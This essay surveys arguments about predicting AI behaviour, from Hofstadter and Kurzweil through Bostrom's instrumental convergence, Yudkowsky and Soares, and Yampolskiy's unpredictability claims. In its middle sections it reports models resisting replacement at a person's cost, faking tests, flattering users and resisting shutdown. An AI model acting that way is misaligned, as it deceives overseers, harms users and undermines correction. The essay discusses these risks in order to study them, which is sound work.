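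Hofstadter was franker about his feelings in an interview the following year, which Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* quotes. He was not disappointed by thirty years of slow progress in AI. If researchers had come anywhere near human intelligence in that time, he said, it would have made him fear "that our minds and souls were not deep". He supposed researchers would get there eventually but didn't want to be around to see it. He saw his apparent pessimism about AI as "a profound kind of optimism" about people, and thought Kurzweil's optimism hid a deeply pessimistic view of the human mind. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, which covers the same interview, adds that he thought Kurzweil's future would "spell the end of human life".

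Someone who would be extremely upset by an outcome is likely to ask for a lot of evidence before expecting it. That doesn't make Hofstadter wrong, and Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines may have swayed him too. But Hofstadter also argued, in effect, that human minds are deep and deep things take a long time to match, so AI must be a long way off. The second step is weak because the time needed to match something depends on the method, and one can sometimes copy a thing without understanding it. Developers trained language models on trillions of words that people had written, so the models could pick up the results of a great deal of human thought without anyone working out how people think.

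### The reversal

Hofstadter was still sceptical of language models in 2022, when he wrote *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* for *The Economist*. He called the achievements of neural networks astonishing and granted that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote fluent and coherent prose. He also showed how it responded to nonsense questions. When he and a colleague asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time in hours and minutes. He concluded that it had absorbed a huge amount of text but had no concepts behind its answers.

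The essay was a fair test of GPT-3 but a poor guide to later models. About a year later, a reader tried some of the same questions on GPT-4, which answered them sensibly. By then Hofstadter had changed his mind. In the interview with Kim, he described the experience as traumatic and said some of his most basic beliefs about the world were collapsing. He worried that machines would soon eclipse the human race. Asked what he meant by "soon", he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

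He changed his mind partly because of a run of surprising successes that he could explain away separately but not together. He listed Deep Blue, then programs that beat the best players of the board game Go, then better translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. Deep Blue's inclusion is striking because in 1996 he had said it had nothing to do with machines becoming intelligent.

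The other part was his own theory of meaning. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random, and he had asked himself why its words meant nothing while his had meaning. He concluded that symbols acquire meaning when they track things in the world consistently and over a long time. He thought ChatGPT's words often did this, unlike his program's. ChatGPT still made absurd mistakes, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (with n = 1 the number is 4). But he reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. Around the same time he said that AI was now "all the time" doing the kind of thinking he cared about most, picking out what different situations have in common, when two years earlier it could not do so reliably.

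Hofstadter kept his old standard for thought and decided that machines were beginning to meet it. This makes his reversal better evidence than a change of mood would be. But it is still one man's judgement, made when he was, by his own account, more depressed than he had been for a very long time.

Hofstadter still did not admire the technology. In July 2023, just over a week after the interview appeared, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that he found language models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because of all the fake text they produce. Later he received dozens of emails from people who believed that their chatbots had become conscious. Marcus reprints his reply to one of them in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* The chatbot passages in these emails were full of talk about recursion and selfhood, and much of it sounded like *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter found them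 glib and empty, like retellings of science-fiction stories about conscious robots. He wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, with suffering, joy, curiosity and the fear of death. He warned his correspondent about the Eliza effect, the mistake that users of Weizenbaum's chatbot had made.

### "Is there an 'I' in AI?"

Hofstadter set out his current position in May 2026, in a short paper with this title in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. The blogger kwnorton quotes much of it in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*. Hofstadter sums up his theory of meaning as "Meaning is as meaning does" and admits, "to my enormous dismay and shock", that language models already do something rather like passing the Turing test, at least much of the time.

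Hofstadter describes a model that was asked how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail. It gave a sensible answer, which Hofstadter thought fit the real world remarkably well, but it added that the upright nail's sharp tip would keep the nail from rolling off, which makes no sense. Melanie Mitchell, a complex systems researcher and his former student, tried a similar puzzle on a different model, using a full glass of water, some pudding, a marshmallow and a toothpick. The model suggested standing the glass on the marshmallow. Hofstadter writes that such blunders revive his "great doubt" about whether language models have concepts at all, and that this doubt is "a huge relief".

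Blunders like these are evidence that a model doesn't understand physical objects as a person does, since nobody who had handled a marshmallow would put a full glass on it. They are much weaker evidence about future models. In 2023, Microsoft researchers gave an early version of GPT-4 a puzzle with the same five kinds of object. If Hofstadter's example comes from that test, it was three years old when he published it. The nonsense questions he put to GPT-3 went out of date in about a year. He also says how much he wants the doubt to be justified, which is a reason to give it a little less weight than he does.

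Hofstadter does not expect the relief to last. He thinks having meanings shades gradually into having consciousness, with no sharp line between them. He places today's systems near the low end because they have no lifetime of experience, no memory of particular episodes and "not much of a model of self — but just you wait!" He suspects that a machine with a real "I" will arrive fairly soon, "perhaps even by 2033", and he fears that day.

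Hofstadter tells people to look for an AI whose use of the word "I" rings true to human ears. This is a poor test by his own standards, because the people who sent him their chatbot conversations thought the word rang true, and he told them they had fallen for the Eliza effect. He may be a better judge than they are, but other people can't check his judgement, and developers can train a model to sound more or less like a self. Listeners could therefore disagree about whether a forecast for 2033 that depends on this test had come true.

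### Whether intelligence needed a strange loop

Many readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the idea that self-reference would be the secret of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of them, but in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) he says he now thinks the idea was wrong. He writes that AI systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well enough defined to judge, even though nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, the chips or the training. In his view, models can talk about themselves because they learned to talk about everything.

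Aaronson compares this with the history of computing. A computer can run a program that takes its own code as input, but engineers never had to add that ability, because a machine that can run any program already has it. Building a computer also doesn't require the most famous mathematical uses of self-reference, which are proofs that something is impossible, such as the proof that no consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

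He thought one old idea did hold up, namely that intelligence is largely prediction and that prediction amounts to compression. The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about log₂(1/p) bits. A token given a 50% chance takes one bit, and one given a 1 in 1,024 chance takes ten. So training a model to give the actual next token a higher probability also trains it to compress text.

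Aaronson himself raises one possible defence of Hofstadter, that strange loops might form inside a language model without anyone designing them, as they did in brains. He doubts that anyone who had not grown up with Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about the models. A reader of his post offered another defence, that Hofstadter used self-reference to explain consciousness, not intelligence. Aaronson accepts that this may be right, since consciousness remains as mysterious as ever.

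But Hofstadter's words support Aaronson on the main point. He told Kim he was completely surprised to learn that language models are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the network only from input to output. He would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. There is a kind of loop, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. But Aaronson regards this as ordinary feedback, and it is much simpler than a system that contains a model of itself. Hofstadter had evidently expected thinking, and not just consciousness, to need more than this. He told Kim it made him wonder whether the human mind was less mysterious and complex than he had imagined.

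### Hofstadter and Kurzweil compared

Kurzweil and Hofstadter both measured machines against the human mind, but they disagreed about how much machines would have to match. Kurzweil reduced the brain's work to a number of calculations per second, which machines would eventually reach if computing power kept growing. Hofstadter was impressed by how subtly people use concepts. That subtlety has no unit of measurement, so he couldn't use a trend to estimate how far machines still had to go.

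Kurzweil predicted the timing far better. He was a year out on chess, and his date of 2029 for human-level AI now looks plausible. Hofstadter expected it to take hundreds of years, and has admitted he was wrong. His scepticism was accurate over shorter periods, since no machine came close to fluid human conversation for at least thirty years after 1979. But he mistakenly treated the slow progress of those years as a measure of how deep the mind is, when much of the slowness came from a shortage of computing power.

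Kurzweil and Hofstadter both wrongly supposed that people would have to understand thinking before they could build machines that did it. Kurzweil expected scientists to get the software for intelligence by scanning brains, and Hofstadter tried to find it by studying concepts and analogies. The mistake had little effect on Kurzweil's forecast, because his date depended heavily on hardware, but it made Hofstadter's badly wrong, because his long timescale depended on how much there was to understand.

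Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Hofstadter's of 2033 are now only four years apart, but Kurzweil's is about capability, which people can test by setting tasks. Hofstadter's is about whether a machine is conscious, and that question might remain unsettled even if a system did everything Kurzweil predicts.

Neither forecast helps much in predicting how AI systems will behave. Hofstadter's chess speculation was partly a prediction about behaviour, since he assumed that general intelligence would come with human moods, but today's assistants can discuss poetry at length and will normally still play chess when asked. Kurzweil's expectation that superhuman machines would be humanity's servants had no better support. Knowing that a machine had a real "I" wouldn't show how it would behave either, because people have one and some of them lie and steal. By 2023 Hofstadter had abandoned the idea that a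 very intelligent machine would behave like a moody person. He told Kim that such machines might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches, and that he could not tell whether they would destroy humanity.

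## The view that AI minds need not resemble human minds

Asking how a very talented person would behave leads to predictions like Hofstadter's imaginary chess program, which would rather talk about poetry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people constantly predict machines this way, usually without noticing. He and others argue that a machine could be as intelligent as a person, or far more intelligent, and still have aims and methods unlike any human's.

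### Predicting other minds by using one's own

In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) starts from how people predict each other. They imagine themselves in the other person's place and see what they would want, rather than working out what that person's neurons will do. This worked well for our ancestors because every powerful intelligence they met was another human.

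Genetics explains why humans are similar enough to predict one another's behaviour. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and each gene is carried independently by half the population. Only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would have the whole organ, so it would give the species little advantage. Complex machinery therefore evolves only where almost everyone already has the parts. People vary in temperament, but they share the same basic emotions. AI systems do not share human ancestry.

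Yudkowsky's favourite example of the mistake is the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists probably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. If asked, an artist might have said that advanced aliens would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. The artist would only be defending, with a neutral-sounding argument, a conclusion he had reached by imagining himself as the insect.

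People can attribute human limits to a nonhuman mind even when they know better. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, participants said they believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories about God saving people, they described him in one place, doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. The experiment was about place and attention, so it doesn't show that people misjudge an AI system's goals. But it suggests that reminding people that a machine isn't human will only partly correct their expectations.

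### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a map of every possible mind. All humans fit in a tiny circle, which lies inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and people have met none of the minds outside it. Two AI designs could be less alike than a person and a petunia. A claim about what "AIs" in general will do is therefore very likely to have exceptions, because it covers so many different designs.

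*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill to illustrate how little human minds differ compared with the range of possible minds. Their personalities seem far apart only because people compare them with other humans they know. Their brains had the same structure and the same types of neuron. Bostrom adds that an AI system could be stranger than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and offspring, whereas an AI system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

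Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like that than one with human-like values. This was more plausible in 2012, when people tended to imagine programmers writing a goal into the code. Developers of language models don't write in a goal this way, and their models learn a great deal about human values from human writing. The map shows which minds could exist, but not which ones developers are likely to build.

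### Why intelligence doesn't determine goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, as if intelligence and goals were the axes of a graph and an agent could sit almost anywhere on it. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

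Bostrom disputes the common intuition that a really intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless, or would discover moral truths and act on them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain as everyone does, unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, for instance by moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, a system could be superb at planning without understanding them.

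The thesis is hard to deny when intelligence is defined so narrowly, but it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely. It does mean that nobody can infer good intentions from intelligence alone, as Kurzweil seemed to when he expected superhuman machines to serve humanity.

### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

Bostrom argues that some of an AI system's behaviour is predictable even if it could have almost any goal, because very different goals can require the same intermediate steps. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 20% chance if someone switches it off. It has a strong reason to stay on whether the goal is to make paperclips or to cure malaria.

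Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis: some sub-goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

- survival;
- keeping its present goals, because a paperclip-maker that someone reprograms to make staples will make fewer paperclips;
- becoming more intelligent;
- better technology;
- more resources.

Even a modest goal can give an AI system a reason to acquire more resources. A system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more equipment to check its count, if its goals gave it no reason to stop.

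The view that AI may be very unlike us also leads to predictions, some of which differ from what human psychology suggests. Most people value survival for its own sake. Bostrom's agent values it only as a means to its goal, so it might accept deletion calmly if a copy with the same goal carried on. It would resist changes to its goals more firmly than people, who often let their values drift.

These predictions hold only under certain conditions. The agent needs a goal that extends into the future, so a system whose only goal is to answer the present question has little reason to protect itself. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to know more, and one with strong rivals may have no resources left to take. Agents might also change their own goals so that others will trust their promises. Bostrom expects people to be able to predict an agent's sub-goals but not its particular actions,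 much as Deep Blue's programmers could foresee a win but not the moves.

### Grown, not designed

Bostrom mostly discusses agents with a definite goal and leaves open how they got it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers can't choose the goal because they grow AI systems instead of designing them. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, strengthens whatever improves the model's score soonest, which may not be what the programmers intended. For example, if people give higher ratings to flattering answers, a model may learn to please users when its developers wanted it to help them. Pleasing and helping usually look alike, but agreeing with a user's dangerous delusion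 may please the user without helping.

They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it left them with desires, such as for sex, that usually led them to do so. Birth control then let people satisfy that desire without having children, and birth rates fell sharply.

Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour in ordinary conditions is weak evidence about a system's aims, since strange drives could produce it too. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists cases of bad behaviour in unusual conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. ChatGPT would explain that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, but then encourage such delusions in long conversations. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic constructed,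 nine out of ten models were willing to let a person die, or at least acted as if they were, to avoid being replaced or changed.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that all this behaviour is distinctly human. People cheat, flatter and kill to save themselves. The three have an interest in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but their objection is a good one. For example, instrumental convergence predicts the self-protection in Anthropic's scenario, but so does the idea that models imitate people, who also want to live. The result therefore can't settle which explanation is right. Some of the other examples in the supplement do look less human, such as a model that kept walling *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them.

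Barnett and colleagues also object that no observation could count against the theory, because it takes bad behaviour as revealing alien drives and good behaviour as hiding them. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares, but in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he similarly argues that anyone who treats bad behaviour as evidence should treat good behaviour as evidence too. Writing in late 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, he noted that models which deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly done so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a very strange goal.

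### Which minds training produces

Even if most possible minds are nothing like ours, training might rarely produce them. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the reasoning at issue, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. By this reasoning, a superintelligent system will probably have a bad goal, since far more goals are bad for humanity than good for it.

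Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly address a version about AI systems that hide their aims, and they answer it with a parallel argument about addition. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible rules for assigning an answer to every pair. Researchers trained a network on only 992 of these problems. Almost every rule that fits those 992 gets nearly all the others wrong, because an answer picked at random has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right. Counting alone would suggest that the network should fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

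Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some of these bad networks by rewarding networks for failing on data outside the training set. They were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same task started among similar networks and ended with one that was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who relies on counting alone, but it doesn't show that training gives a system the goals its developers intended. Researchers can check a network's addition on sums it has never seen, but two systems with different goals may behave identically in every test anyone thinks of. Belrose and Pope reply that "goal" is only a convenient description of how a system behaves. If it behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet, they see no further question about its real goals. The disagreement is then about which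 situations a system is likely to meet, and whether they will resemble those its developers tested. A system that becomes much more powerful may face choices that no earlier system had.

Carlsmith gives a more direct reason to expect some resemblance to people. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they need to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers shape their behaviour. By contrast, evolution couldn't have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they didn't know what genes were. Carlsmith adds that some concepts may be useful to any system that has to understand the same world. Researchers who look inside models do often find concepts that people recognise, though he admits they may just be better at noticing those.

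Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that understanding people is different from being like them, since one needn't be drunk to predict what a drunk person will say. This is correct, but it shows only that a model could understand kindness without being kind. Some researchers go further than Carlsmith and expect training on human writing to produce human-like characters. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a partial resemblance might not make an AI system safe. A system that acts kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, because its reasons for acting kindly may not apply in the future.

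Both sides also use the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues say it fails because natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like human learning. For example, children who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. The post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests comparing training to selective breeding instead, in which someone chooses the traits.

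Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ greatly but draw the opposite conclusion. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little to encode a complete guide to when lying is safe. Making people actually care about their friends was a simpler way to make them seem like good friends. Gradient descent can store far more patterns in a model, so it could teach the model to sound friendly in countless situations without making it care about anyone. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of what a trained model cares about. The analogy can suggest what might go wrong, but it is a poor basis for a confident prediction either way.

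### Underestimating a different kind of mind

Anthropocentric bias, by contrast, makes people expect too little of machines. In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world chess champion. He called the idea "ridiculous" because he thought chess needed intuition and imagination. In the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, the computer gave up a pawn for the kind of long-term advantage Kasparov had thought no computer could understand, and he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move".

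In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Kasparov expected a chess machine to play like a person without intuition, making the logical moves and missing the creative ones. But Deep Blue, they say, was searching for moves that won. Since a creative move is usually one that wins in a way people find surprising, Deep Blue reached the same move as a creative human player by a different method.

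Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms that this anthropocentric bias takes when people test language models. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, researchers can ask a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often score better with the second method, because a model can follow a rule of grammar without being good at answering questions about grammar.

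Comparisons between people and AI systems can be unfair. In one study, humans beat language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but the humans had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the humans or better.

When a model fails a test, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks the ability being tested or some other skill the test requires. Models can solve letter puzzles like Hofstadter's, but they do worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a tool. People could explain away any failure in this way, so the explanation needs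 a test. If counting is the obstacle, a model should improve when it can run a small counting program.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other form mechanistic chauvinism. The critic who dismisses the adding network is guilty of it. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start with humans, the only undisputed example of thinking in language. But if the definition of an ability includes the way humans do it, no experiment could show that a machine has it.

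### Human-like in some ways and not in others

Language models are hard to place on Yudkowsky's map because how human they seem depends on which of their features one considers. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, draws a different map, with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. He calls the empty region for beings that are highly conscious but hardly human-like the "void of inscrutability". He argues that if people could make no sense of a being's behaviour, however complex, the word "conscious" would have no use in describing it.

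Shanahan places chatbots at the edge of this void. They use language very much as people do, but otherwise he finds them more exotic than a bee or an octopus, which have bodies and share an evolutionary history with us. Their relation to time is especially odd, because an operator could pause a model for a year between two words without changing the rest of its answer, while a person can't stop halfway through catching a ball. Shanahan admits that the diagram is philosophically shaky and serves a rhetorical purpose, and it can't be used to forecast behaviour. His description of chatbots is more helpful, because it shows why a human-like conversation is poor evidence that a system is human-like in other ways.

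AI researchers make human comparisons too. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) measured how often they do so in the abstracts of research papers. Ibrahim and Cheng hid words such as "model" and used a small language model to estimate how likely each pronoun was to fill the gap. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if, in at least one sentence, "he" and "she" together were more likely than "it". Among 158,847 computer science papers, the share with anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

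These figures are about wording, and a researcher can write that a model "believes" something without meaning it literally. Ibrahim and Cheng think the assumptions behind the wording matter more. They identify five: that human-like methods are the best way to train models, that safe models must reason about human values, that tests for humans are good tests for models, that human-like behaviour comes from human-like intentions, and that talking to a model is like talking to a person.

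Some of these assumptions lead to bad predictions. An exam designed for humans may miss weaknesses that people don't have, such as a model's tendency to do worse when the task or the correct answer is rare in its training data. Researchers also often assume that models should reason step by step in words, as people seem to, but some have trained models to reason using their internal numerical states instead. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to notice when they are comparing models to humans and to consider alternatives. They don't want to abandon these comparisons, which have led to advances including step-by-step reasoning.

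### What one can still infer

If this view is right, knowing that a system is intelligent or sounds human is not enough to predict what it will want. This applies to frightening predictions as well as comforting ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AI systems will take revenge for years of unpaid work, because intelligence does not require resentment. By the same reasoning, nobody can assume that a system's motives will be alien just because most possible minds are.

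Better predictions require information about the particular system. Bostrom suggests that if designers know how to give a system a goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. Yudkowsky compares this to an engineer designing a bridge to hold 30 tonnes, which is possible even though nobody can say whether an arbitrary structure would hold that weight. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that developers of language models can't yet design a model to have a chosen goal in this way. Bostrom also suggests that a system copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives if the copying didn't damage them. Training on human writing is a much looser kind of copying, so it gives weaker grounds for expecting human motives. Where neither approach works, instrumental convergence still gives a rough idea of what a capable agent with long-term goals would seek.

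People can also test the system. Carlsmith points out that image classifiers can make mistakes no human would make when someone alters a picture to fool them, but are still reliable enough for many practical uses. People can measure how often such a program is right without knowing what it is like inside. He has some hope that the same will be true of AI systems that follow instructions. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives to stop an AI system smarter than people from seizing power, because people would find it harder to predict how those motives would apply in a situation they had never tested.

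## The view that smarter or emergent systems cannot be predicted in advance

Carlsmith worries about situations that nobody has tested. Some writers go further and argue that certain systems are unpredictable in principle, however much anyone knows about them. Vernor Vinge and Roman Yampolskiy argue that a mind may be unable to foresee the choices of a more intelligent one. Other arguments, from the theory of computation, apply even to very simple programs.

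### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote novels. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once such intelligence existed, he wrote, "our models must be discarded".

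Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, by trying things out in the real world, while humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and they might create even more intelligent machines. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

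Vinge thought some things about a future with superhuman machines could still be predicted. In the same paper, he predicted that laws against building them would fail because the competitive advantage of having them is so great. He also expected the new minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects comments from thirteen of the 34 people he invited, with Vinge's replies. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two of the critics at length, although Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is himself pessimistic about prediction. One of the two, Bostrom, expected a superintelligence to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the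 speed of light. He also thought that people could use economics to predict some of the behaviour of competing agents, and that the values of the people who built the first superintelligence would largely determine what the world became. The other, the physicist Michael Nielsen, called it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions, because the laws of physics would still exclude some possibilities.

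Nielsen's point is more secure than Bostrom's predictions, but it rules out very little. It implies, for example, that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Bostrom's predictions would be more informative if they were right, but they need more assumptions. An agent will colonise space only if it wants resources, as instrumental convergence suggests it will. Its builders' values will matter only if the builders can give it those values, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

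The programmer Hal Finney criticised the comparison with animals in an email discussion that followed (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). People often say that superhuman minds will be to humans as humans are to insects. Finney pointed out that insects predict humans quite well for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches live successfully alongside us. Perhaps humans could predict a superintelligence in a similarly limited way. This is a fair reply to the claim that nothing would be predictable, but it isn't very reassuring, because insects evolved their instincts over millions of years as those that guessed wrong died, and these instincts don't help them anticipate a new insecticide.

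Hanson thought that any creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels in a general way, if only slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer and fell back on a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, although his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The milder claim is easy to believe, but it implies only that forecasts will get worse, not by how much.

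### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy tries to make the strong claim exact. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know what the objectives are. His proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
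3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

Even if every step is sound, the proof shows only that any given person will fail to predict at least one decision, because the contradiction requires someone who can predict *all* of them. It doesn't show whether that person would miss one decision in two or one in a billion, or whether the missed decisions matter.

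Many decisions are easy to predict. When a chess program has only one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict it, however strong the program is. A strong player can also be more predictable than a beginner. In a simple position with one winning move, an expert will find it, while a beginner might play any of several moves. These examples count against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that an observer's surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence.

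Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make better-than-random statistical predictions and can often foresee the overall result. Someone could therefore know that a system refuses 70% of requests of a certain kind without knowing which ones it will refuse. Such a forecast can be perfectly calibrated, and the proof doesn't rule it out.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that anyone who can work out the same decisions as a system must be as smart as it is. Someone who can't multiply large numbers can predict what a calculator will display by using another calculator. Similarly, someone with a copy of an AI system could give it the same input and read its decision. If the system chooses its words partly at random, running the copy many times would show how likely each decision is. Yampolskiy could reply that he means a person without such help, but developers have it. The copy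 must receive the same information as the original, though, and if it takes a month to complete a month-long project, it gives no advance warning.

The word "smarter" is also ambiguous. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark this result as proved but not rigorously, and query the definition of "superhuman". If a superintelligence only has to be better than people overall, a person may still match it on many decisions. If it has to be better at every decision, no system could qualify, because no system can choose better than a person when a game allows only one legal move.

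A system doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them either. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital, a website about AI safety, that a system less competent than a human could still have unpredictable strategies if it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible, though people can still make AI safer. That impossibility doesn't follow from unpredictability. A program that can only output legal chess moves may surprise a grandmaster with every move without hurting anybody. Whether unforeseen actions are dangerous depends on what the system can do, and an AI agent with internet access can do a great deal.

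### What Rice's theorem rules out

Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, which the logician H. G. Rice published in 1953. It concerns non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour, rather than its code. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no single procedure can check every possible program and always finish with the correct answer about whether the program has it.

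Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints the word "launch". To find out whether a given program P ever stops, they could write a program Q that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "launch". Q prints the word only if P stops, so checking Q would show whether P stops.

But Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If one existed, someone could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite, running forever if the answer was "stops" and stopping if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong. A perfect "launch" checker therefore can't exist, and a similar argument rules out a perfect checker for any other non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

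Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will never print "launch", and one that adds up a hundred numbers and prints the total will stop. Engineers can also write programs in a restricted style that makes such proofs easier. A checker can still be very useful if it gives correct answers for many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest.

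The theorem isn't even the main obstacle to verifying a language model. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it always finishes. Suppose someone wants to know whether it could ever write "launch" within 1,000 tokens of a ten-token prompt. In principle they could check every prompt. But if the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ prompts, or about 10⁴⁷. The problem is the number of cases, not undecidability. (An agent that can write unlimited notes and run its own programs comes closer to the kind of system Turing and Rice had in mind.)

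People also have to define a property before they can check it. Whether a system prints "launch" is precise, but whether its answer harms anybody depends on what people do with the answer.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. They are right about guarantees meant to cover every possible program, but a particular program can be guaranteed secure if its designers have made it simple enough to reason about. The developers of today's large models have not done this.

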